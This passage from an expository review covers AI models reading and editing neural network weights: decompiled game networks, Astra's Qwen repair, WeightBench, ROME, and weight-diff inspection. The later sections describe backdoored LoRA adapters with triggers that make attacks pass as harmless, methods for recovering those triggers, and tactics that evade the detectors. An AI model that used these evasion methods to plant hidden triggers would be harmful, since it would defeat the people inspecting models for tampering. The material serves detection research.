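These games suit the method because their input is a grid of zeros and ones and a few rules are enough to play well. Nobody has a short list of rules for recognizing handwritten digits, so Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that classifies digits in 28×28-pixel images, again in one reply and without access to the images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
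|---|---|
| Astra's networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training the same architecture on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, then matched them with several imagined versions of each digit. Its networks recognized 74–86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17–23% of the 9s. Guessing would give about 10% overall, so Astra turned a vague idea of what digits look like into working weights. Accuracy was just as good (49.4%) when the prompt asked for a network for digits rotated by a quarter turn, which again makes memory an unlikely explanation. But a few lines of code that average example digits are much more accurate, and they need only data.

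### Turning written networks back into code

Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra's Breakout network encoded a program, so they tried to recover it. They gave the weights, along with the game's rules and source code, to two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Astra. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

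Both agents' Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the Turing team tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The agents also agreed on how the network works. It ignores the bricks, and uses two of its six first-layer neurons to track which way the ball is moving and the other four to predict where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls.

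Two further results suggest that the agents understood the network and did not just write a sensible player from the rules of Breakout. First, they also decompiled bad networks by other models, including one that scored only 1 point, and their programs reproduced the mistakes. Second, when the researchers withheld all information about the game, both agents still wrote programs that matched Astra's network in every board situation. They even worked out that the inputs formed a 10×10 grid.

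Large weights make exact decompilation easier. The neurons that decide the move in Astra's network are always fully on or off, so the decompiled programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. The Breakout network that Opus 5.5 wrote uses weights of only about 3 for its decisions, and its translation is exact only on boards that can occur in a game.

### Why trained networks are harder to decompile

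All the networks in these decompilation tests had been written by language models. Training produces something quite different:

| Breakout network | Share of weights in use | Median size of those weights | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Opus 5.5's | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

Decompiling a trained network into Python is useful only if it gives a shorter description of the network. Any network can be rewritten as code, but if a neuron with several hundred nonzero weights becomes a line that adds several hundred products, the code is just the same network in another notation. A network compiled from a short program is certain to have a shorter description, but a trained network may not have one, or may have one that is only approximately right. Gradual responses make decompiling harder, because an "if" statement can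 replace a neuron that is always on or off, but not one that outputs 0.29 in one case and 0.72 in another. It is also harder if features are in superposition, as in the previous sections, because a neuron then doesn't correspond to one variable.

There is a recent dispute over how common superposition is in large models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related side jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result that some readers have oversold, and he warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Even if the estimate is right, knowing the main job of most neurons is still far from having a program that gives the same output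 every time.

### Naming what a trained network does

The MIT report also includes tests on trained networks. The researchers trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then gave Astra each network's 17,253 weights as text and asked which game the network played. Astra named all four without using tools. In the Turing replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance after the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they were getting the answer from the weights, not the wording of the question.

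The weights are more informative than they might seem, because most of them can be matched to a known grid square and channel. Each network receives a 10×10 grid in five channels, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs, each with a weight to every one of the 32 neurons in the first layer. The first layer therefore contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, or 93%.

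In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned this layer into a picture with three lines of Python. For each input, he took the square root of the sum of its 32 squared weights, so inputs with weights further from zero get higher values. In a heatmap of these values, the Breakout network's agent channel has a bright row at the bottom, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man heatmap shows the corridors of the maze.

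This pattern is a side effect of training. The training program changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If the paddle never appears on a square, the input for that square is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The heatmap therefore roughly shows where objects appeared during training.

To find out whether language models read more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own. They showed them to Astra with the original prompt, three times each:

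| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, reached through moving hazards | That the ship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, in which doing nothing whacks a mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | Which action whacks |
| A shooter on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | An agent that stays on one row | Firing, in two runs of three, and the fact that missed shots wrap around the screen |

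In the third run on the shooter, Astra inferred from the weights alone that an agent that never leaves its row must use "up" and "down" for something else, and suggested firing. It gave this answer 64% confidence and made the inference only once. For the asteroid game, Astra answered "Frogger" every time, even though its description of the game was nearly right.

These networks are tiny, and the layout was the easiest thing to find in them. An inspector would usually care more about the mechanics, such as what an action does in a given situation. When Goworek and colleagues tried the approach on poisoned language models, Astra could often pick out the suspicious one but never described what was wrong with it.

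Smaller models can do some of this reading. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports a success with one of the game networks. Over 33 runs per game, the Turing team found that Qwen 3.8 27B was right a little under 40% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. However, a confident answer is not good evidence that a model has read the weights correctly. For shuffled game networks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" 7 times out of 8, with a median confidence of 80%.

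One MIT experiment went beyond the input layer. The researchers removed the input and output layers from three small language models that process text letter by letter, and Astra, this time with Python, had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. It found exactly the right heads in all three models. According to Goworek and colleagues, it did this by multiplying weight matrices, the method Elhage and colleagues had published. Astra also correctly named each model's training language in all six attempts, with confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. Maier considers the copying-head result stronger because the researchers could check it against measurements.

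### Reasoning or remembering

An LLM can also answer correctly because it knows which networks people usually train. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The prompts gave every weight as text but didn't name the classes or the dataset, and Opus couldn't use any tools.

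Two of the networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Opus named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. The output weights supported this answer because they separated classes 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are vehicles in the usual numbering, from the other six, which are animals.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Opus correctly found from the weights that these four outputs belonged together, but it interpreted them from memory using the usual numbering, so every pair of classes it named was wrong. Output 2, for example, was now "airplane", but in the usual numbering it is "bird".

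Other mistakes fit this explanation. Opus also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks that classified photographs of fast food. It mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled an output "frog" when the feature that output favoured responded most to trees. Even when the weights were shuffled, its best guess was CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. A network's shape, with ten outputs and an input sized for small colour images, may be enough to suggest that answer.

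Opus did, however, correctly infer from the stored statistics that Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates. PyTorch starts each running variance at 1 and, by default, replaces a tenth of it at every update. After three updates, 0.9³, or about 73%, of the starting value is left, so a channel that never varies would have a running variance of about 0.73. Opus also reported tracing a computation through the middle layers, but several of its claims about that computation were false.

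Ahmed concludes that Opus combines local arithmetic with knowledge of familiar datasets. Most of the results come from single runs, and he did not test Astra. His task was harder than the MIT one because the prompts named the input channels only as red, green and blue.

### The dispute over the MIT report

Takehi and colleagues claim that language models read and write weights "natively", and "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They predict that language models will soon optimize weights by reasoning about them, and see uses for this in both training and interpretability. As Maier says, very few claims about AI abilities are this easy to check, because Takehi and colleagues released the full logs of their experiments, including every prompt and all the code that Astra ran. An audit of all 1,125 model turns found no use of forbidden tools.

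The logs also show that "natively" covers quite different situations. In the best-known result, a repair that raised a small Qwen model's mathematics score, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model. Honnibal (2026) complains in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that readers will assume the repair came from looking at raw weights.

| Experiment | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
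| Name the game a network plays | None | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | None | 3 of 3 |
| Find copying heads in small language models | Python | All found, no false alarms |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | None | From 0 of 256 attempts to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks for three MinAtar games | None | 517 in Breakout |
| Write a Go network | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | Up to 84% of games won against small PPO networks |
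| Pick the sycophantic model of a pair | Python, later also attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 |
| Stop a Qwen model from repeating itself | Python, up to 50 runs of the model | Fewer endless answers |

The number of trials also varies a lot. The car and the MinAtar networks went through about a thousand test episodes each, so their scores are reliable, but each result comes from a single edit or a single network. Random guessing would pick the right model in all three pairs one time in eight. In the image generators, the last layer's weights connect directly to pixels, so those weights already look somewhat like the shape.

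Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher could have done all of this. He points out that people have written small networks by hand before and that the Qwen repair followed a known recipe. He compares the work to a language model patching a compiled binary, which is impressive, but the best way to change a program is still to edit the source and recompile it, and the equivalent for networks is training. Goworek and colleagues add that running a frontier model may well cost more than training the small networks it writes.

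This leaves open where the ability came from. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned it from earlier human-led experiments of the same kind. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that it came from later training, perhaps on long programming tasks, rather than from a new base model. They compared how many tokens several models split the same twelve texts into. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra gave identical counts, as expected if OpenAI had kept training the same base model, although a company can also reuse an old tokenizer for a new base model.

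Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the replication's code, nobody has independently reviewed that code, and most results come from one to five runs.

### WeightBench

If a language-model agent can run a network without limit, it can find a good edit by trial and error without understanding any weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark designed to limit such trial and error. Its 42 tasks use networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The agent works in a sealed environment that measures its calculations and looks for chains of operations that amount to running the network. In a test with 29 ways of cheating, the audit flagged 28 and the environment blocked the other one. None of the honest runs raised an alarm.

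The benchmark also guards against memorized answers. Before each release, a program reorders and rotates the networks' internal dimensions, which changes their weights but not the functions they compute.

The score for a task is

S = G · e^(−2.23·D) · (1 − 0.1·u) · (1 − 0.1·c)

where G is the improvement as a share of what was possible, D is the damage to other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that the agent used. Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement, damages other abilities by 10% and uses half of each budget. It scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.43. The budgets can cost an agent at most 19% of its score, so damage matters much more than thrift.

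| Track (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (10) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Repairing (13) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| Recognizing impossible edits (5) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Writing from scratch (6) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Compressing without data (8) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
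| Average of the tracks, 38 shared tasks | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Scores vary more between models on writing than on the other tasks, and the two best models are good at it. This agrees with the Breakout results and extends them to models other than Astra. To recognize impossible edits, the agents had to distinguish abilities the network never learned from abilities that something in the weights blocks, which an edit can unblock. The Claude models scored at about chance on this task.

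All the scores are lower bounds because the audit set aside 39 of 312 runs as suspicious, and these count as zero until a person reviews them. Nobody has reviewed them yet. This affected DeepSeek most, with 13 of its 42 runs set aside. GPT-6.1-sol's lead over Opus is also small, given that GPT-6.1-sol attempted each task only once.

The repair scores are harder to compare because GPT-6.1-sol skipped the four tasks about language models that get stuck in loops. Opus averaged about 0.46 on the nine repair tasks that both it and GPT-6.1-sol attempted. On the four loop tasks, Opus scored above zero on three and Sonnet on one, while Haiku and DeepSeek scored zero on all of them. No agent's repairs came close to those that Marasini and colleagues obtained for language models by fitting the change with gradients.

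## Editing weights to change one behaviour

Most people who want to change one behaviour of a trained model fine-tune it. Fine-tuning does not require knowing how the model works, but it also does not confine the change to the intended behaviour. Training a model on customer emails to teach it a company's tone can also change how it writes code. An adapter restricts the form of the change, and its owner can detach it later, but training still determines what the adapter does.

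Repeated updates can do cumulative damage to a model. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes SEAL, an MIT system in which a language model writes its own fine-tuning data and trains on it. New updates made the model considerably worse at earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

After fine-tuning a model, its owner can add or subtract the change itself. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtract the base model's weights θ from the fine-tuned weights θ′ to get a task vector τ, then add a multiple of it to the base model:

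τ = θ′ − θ

new weights = θ + λτ

For the fine-tuned |x| network, with weights of 1.02, −0.97, 0.99 and 1.01 instead of 1, −1, 1 and 1, the task vector is (0.02, 0.03, −0.01, 0.01). Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 gives a model halfway between it and the base model. Setting λ to −1 gives weights of 0.98, −1.03, 1.01 and 0.99, which should change the behaviour in the opposite direction. For instance, subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text can make the base model less toxic.

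The models must share a base model and number their neurons in the same order, or the vector will change the wrong weights. People also add the vectors of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills. Because outputs depend on weights nonlinearly, the combined model can behave unlike any of the fine-tuned models, so it needs its own tests.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Locate-and-edit methods look for the weights behind a behaviour and then compute a change to them. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for changing single facts. They gave a model the start of a factual sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and disrupted the activations for the subject's name. Then they restored activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The activations that mattered most were those of the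 middle MLPs (layers of neurons between the attention layers) at the last token of the name.

ROME treats the output matrix W of one such layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the name form a key k, and the table returns the value Wk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method uses gradients to find a value v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that it returns v for k:

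W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The update is a rank-1 matrix. C is the average of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text, and its inverse shifts the update towards directions in which those keys usually have small components.

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has two scores, one for "Paris" and one for "Rome". W has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), and the Eiffel Tower's key k is (1, 1), so the table returns (5, 0). The editor wants (0, 5). Keys in ordinary text usually have a larger second number, so C has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0.25) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25. The update adds (−4, −1) to the first row of W and (4, 1) to the second, so W′ has the rows (1, −1) and (4, 1).

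| Subject | Key | Original scores (Paris, Rome) | After moving the Eiffel Tower | After a second edit to restore the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 4, 1 |
| Louvre | (1, 0) | 5, 0 | 1, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Big Ben | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The first edit also moves the Louvre to Rome, because the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. The second edit puts the Louvre back but mostly undoes the first. An editor can solve for several facts together, as Meng's later method MEMIT does. In this small table, however, an exact solution for both facts changes Big Ben's scores to −5 and 5. Real keys have thousands of numbers and overlap less, but successive edits can still disturb one another.

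An edit can also change too little. After the edit, a model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still recommend it to visitors to Paris, because the second answer starts from a different key. MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, asks questions that use an edited fact as one step, such as who the prime minister is married to after an edit changes who is prime minister. Models edited with the methods of the time recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on such questions. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites MQuAKE as evidence that a successful local change need not carry over to broader behaviour.

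### How GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B

The MIT report's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed a behaviour rather than a fact. This small language model has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. The model's documentation already included a warning about this fault.

Astra tested the model on problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Astra was allowed 50 runs, or "forward passes", each on a batch averaging 64 problems, as Kundu reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026). Of the first 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

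Astra traced the loops to one direction, u, which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the activations. Astra changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each layer. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published checkpoint with the original and found that one formula describes the change to those neurons' weights:

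W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here u has length 1. If the neurons wrote 0.1 along u before the edit, they now write 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and their output in perpendicular directions stays the same. The edit therefore reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong, rather than just deleting it.

The MIT team also tried smaller budgets:

| | Original model | 10 passes | 25 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
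| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 7.9% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 33.1% |

Astra found an edit that stopped most of the loops only in the run with 50 passes, so it is hard to rule out that it found the edit by search rather than by understanding. Ahmed raises this possibility for such edits.

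The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to between 7.0% and 7.7% after runs with 5 to 50 passes. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

### Whether the repair added ability

Critics say that the edit removed a fault without making Qwen better at mathematics, and most of the evidence supports them. In Syed's tests, the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking mode off, which is the default. Kundu found no loops in 256 answers to easy problems with this setting. A user could therefore have got most of the improvement by leaving thinking mode off instead of editing the weights.

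The gain also depends on the sampling settings, which control how the engine picks tokens. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Pyke that found the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. One setting is the temperature, a number the engine divides every token's score by before choosing. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, which helps a model escape from a loop. The MIT team used 0.6. When Kundu ran the unedited model at 1.0, it scored 19.6%, which left less for an edit to repair. Syed shortened the limit to 4,096 tokens and dropped a penalty that discourages repeated tokens. With those changes, Astra's edit raised the score only from about 15% to about 19%.

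However, the result is reproducible under the MIT settings. Syed measured 52.1% for the published checkpoint, counting only finished answers. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the task and a practice tool that also reported average activations. Claude's edits raised the score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. Claude did not improve Gemma either.

Claude found a different repair, which changed the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking section, and scaled down all the scores. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the temperature, so part of this edit only did what a sampling setting can do. Kundu tested the scaling alone and found that it produced about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

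Ordinary training can also repair the fault. Syed collected Qwen's own correct answers to practice problems, found the weights with the largest gradients and trained only those. Changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% at the 4,096-token limit, and his edits took two to nine minutes to train on one GPU. Training 1,398 random weights barely helped (16.3%), but training 139,750 random weights worked (43.4%). So the small share of weights in Astra's edit is weak evidence that the edit is precise, because gradient training can fix this fault through almost any set of weights that size.

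Syed could also explain much of what his edits did. They concentrate on four inputs in the first three layers whose values hardly change from token to token. If an input is always about 2, raising its output weights by (0.1, −0.05) adds (0.2, −0.1) at every token. Qwen's layers have no biases, so this is an easy way to add a constant. When he instead added three fixed vectors to the unedited model, it solved 45.8% of 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for an edit confined to those four inputs.

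Syed thinks that Astra's edit does more than this and improves the reasoning itself when the model has enough tokens. Of the answers that finish, 76.8% are correct, compared with 52.2% for his 1,398-weight edit. But only about two-thirds of the answers finish, and those may be the easier problems. Better evidence comes from adding Astra's edit to a larger one of Syed's, much like adding task vectors. Under the MIT settings, the combination with Syed's edit at half strength scored 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's alone, and used about half as many tokens. At full strength, the combination scored 49.7%. Syed chose among three strengths using the test problems, so 62.2% is probably a little too high. Long reasoning does seem to help Qwen once it can finish, but Qwen may already have had this ability, hidden by the loops.

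### Repeating the search on other tasks

Hu and colleagues had Astra carry out 16 such searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and its larger relative Qwen3.5-9B, each with a budget of 50 requests. Three searches with the same goal, better mathematics in the small model, found quite different edits:

| Search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
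| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The first edit had mostly good side effects. It raised scores by 20.10 points on SciBench, a test of scientific problem solving, and by 12.18 on IFEval, and left scientific coding unchanged. Gains on so many tasks suggest that the edit removed a general fault rather than adding a mathematical skill. Some other edits lowered scores on tasks they were not meant to affect. Marasini and colleagues likewise conclude from WeightBench that language models cannot patch networks precisely enough to avoid harming other behaviour.

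Scores on practice problems were a poor predictor of test scores. One edit raised the larger model's practice score in mathematics by almost 30 points but lowered its MATH-500 score from 97.70% to 97.35%. In six of the 16 searches, including that one, Astra kept the original weights. An agent that tries many edits and keeps the one with the best practice score partly selects for luck, so the final test needs problems that weren't used in the search.

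### How to check an edit

An edit can remove something useful along with a fault, including a model's refusals to help with harmful requests. A careful check has six steps:

1. Before editing, write down the test problems, the sampling settings and the score that will count as success. Set aside problems for the final test.
2. Apply the edit to a copy and run both versions with the same random seeds. *Self-WSP* (2026), in which Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, also checks each edit on two practice batches with no problems in common.
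3. Test the target behaviour under several settings, and compare the edit with cheaper remedies such as a different temperature or a short training run.
4. Rephrase the test questions and ask about consequences. For an edited fact, this includes questions that mention the new answer but not the subject.
5. Test unrelated tasks and refusals, then compare the two models' token probabilities on ordinary text.
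6. Store the changed positions with their old values, restore them on another copy and check that its hash matches the original.

Small tests often can't show whether an edit harmed a model's performance on unrelated tasks. With thinking off, Syed's largest edit lowered Qwen's score on the programming test HumanEval from 34.1% to 29.3%. That is a difference of eight problems out of 164, which could easily be chance, and only a larger test would show whether the edit did real damage.

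Comparing probabilities can detect changes too small to alter an answer. The usual measure is KL divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the edited model give each token. If the original gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. But the average over many tokens can hide rare changes. A divergence of 5 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to the average, so evaluators should also check the largest values.

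Storing old values is safer than storing differences, because rounding can stop subtraction from undoing an addition. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The spacing is finer below 1, so then subtracting 0.003 gives 0.996. In Astra's edit, rounding left 884 of the 131,072 weights at their old values. At two bytes for each old value and four for its position, the record takes less than 1 MB. Writing the old values back restores the original model only if nobody has trained it since the edit.

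A programmer can read the changed lines in a software patch and trace which other code calls them. Astra's diff, however, is a list of numbers in two matrices that process every token of every text. Syed's formula reduces the list to one direction, u, and a factor. It doesn't show which texts make the neurons write along u, so he had to measure that on real answers. The neurons wrote only 40–56% more along u in looping answers than in finished ones, so the edit also alters how the model processes answers that never had the fault.

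## Finding tampering by comparison with a trusted copy

Astra's repair changed about 130,000 of Qwen's 800 million weights. Anyone who has the original model can find the changed weights by subtracting the original checkpoint from the repaired one. The result, called a weight diff, is much easier to compute than to interpret.

### Computing the diff

An inspector can proceed as follows:

1. Download the base model that the suspect's publisher names, from the base's own publisher, and check its signature. If the publisher names no base, a lineage test can show whether a likely candidate is related.
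2. Put both models in the same form. Some software stores a matrix with rows and columns exchanged, or joins the query, key and value matrices into one. If someone has shuffled the neurons, pair them up again. Use copies saved at the same precision.
3. Subtract the base's arrays from the suspect's. Compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat template as text, because a weight diff doesn't cover them.
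4. Divide the size of each array's change by the size of the original array, then do the same for each neuron. The size here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
5. Work out what the largest changes do, and test the suspect on inputs that should trigger them.

Numerical precision matters because fine-tuning can change weights very little. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured clean fine-tunes whose changes were 0.06–0.11% of the size of the base weights. Rounding a 32-bit number to bfloat16 typically shifts it by 0.1–0.2%. If one model is stored in 32-bit and the other in bfloat16, the rounding differences between them can therefore be larger than the changes from training.

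### Changes that a matrix's total size hides

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and each neuron's weights have size 1. The whole matrix then has size √12,000, or about 110. If an attacker changes the weights of 7 neurons by 1 each, the diff has size √7, or about 2.6, which is 2.4% of the matrix's size. A fine-tune that changes every neuron's weights by 2.4% produces a diff of the same size.

The largest change to a single neuron is 100% in the attack and 2.4% in the fine-tune, a difference of about 41-fold. An attacker can make the whole-matrix figure resemble Khilar's clean fine-tunes by changing the 7 neurons by only 4% each, which comes to about 0.1% of the matrix, but the per-neuron figures still differ 41-fold.

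Looking at neurons separately can also miss a change spread evenly across them. If an attacker changes every neuron by 0.1% along the same input direction, no neuron stands out. But the diff is a rank-1 matrix, so SVD finds a single component that accounts for the whole change. If the changes were random, the strongest component of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have only about 3% of the diff's total size. Astra's edit to Qwen would stand out both in the neuron-by-neuron comparison and in the SVD.

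### Detecting backdoored adapters

An adapter is already a weight diff, so the inspector can examine it without the base model. It is also easy to poison. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to classify prompts as attacks or harmless text. Adding 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, made one adapter label every attack that began with a trigger phrase as harmless. It was still about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

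Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's changes in few directions, because it links one trigger to one response. They examined the changes to the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer and computed five statistics for each, which makes 20 features:

- the largest singular value, which is the strength of the strongest part that SVD finds
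- the total size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. Values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09.

For each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the researchers trained a separate classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. All three classifiers labelled every test adapter correctly.

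The test was narrow, however. It used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", and adapters of the same rank in the same layer. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets behind the clean training adapters. There were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters. The researchers also did not test the method against an attacker who knows which features it uses and trains the adapter to spread its changes more evenly.

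A detector that works on one base model may fail on another. Lelle measured how much the size of the change varies among an adapter's matrices. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly (an AUC of 1). For one with 7 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. At that size, the random seed used in training affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did. Even on the smaller model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

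*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, similarly reports that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and much less well on large ones. The two adapter detectors don't need the base model's weights, but someone has to calibrate them on clean and poisoned adapters made for the same base.

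### Recovering a trigger from the diff

Khilar tried to find the trigger itself in fully fine-tuned models. The models answered questions about capital cities, sometimes after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored ones agreed with the wrong answer if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and otherwise answered normally.

If fine-tuning teaches a model to watch for a token, the early matrices that read this token should change in a way that affects it more than other tokens. For each token, the method therefore computes

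σ = ‖ΔW·x‖

where x is the input that the token typically produces at that layer of the base model. ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus that of a trusted reference, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base.

On its own, σ is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method corrects for this by comparing several clean fine-tunes with one another, which gives each token a normal mean μ and standard deviation s. It then ranks tokens by

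z = (σ − μ)/s

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, and its usual mean is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose "ledger" scores 4.0, and its usual mean is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.5, compared with 8 for "ledger". In the real test with this trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. The inspector needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, but does not have to run the suspect model.

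Attackers can avoid detection by changing where or how they train:

| Attack | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Leave layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leave layers 0–12 unchanged, then add harmless changes there | 0 of 16 |
| Penalize σ for the trigger during training | 0 of 2 at every penalty strength |

The method scans only layers 0–8, so an attacker can put the backdoor in later layers and fill the earlier ones with random noise of a normal size. This noise did not weaken the backdoor in any of the eight models where Khilar tried this. With the penalty, the backdoor also still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same.

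In the penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger, though with more false leads. Khilar also tried choosing which layers to scan by how much they had changed, but attackers could defeat such rules, for instance by briefly training an untouched layer on clean data.

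The method detects a mark that training leaves in the weights, which may not be what makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. All the models counted in these results had 0.4 billion parameters or fewer, and a far larger model may not carry such a clear mark.

### Reading the diff as words

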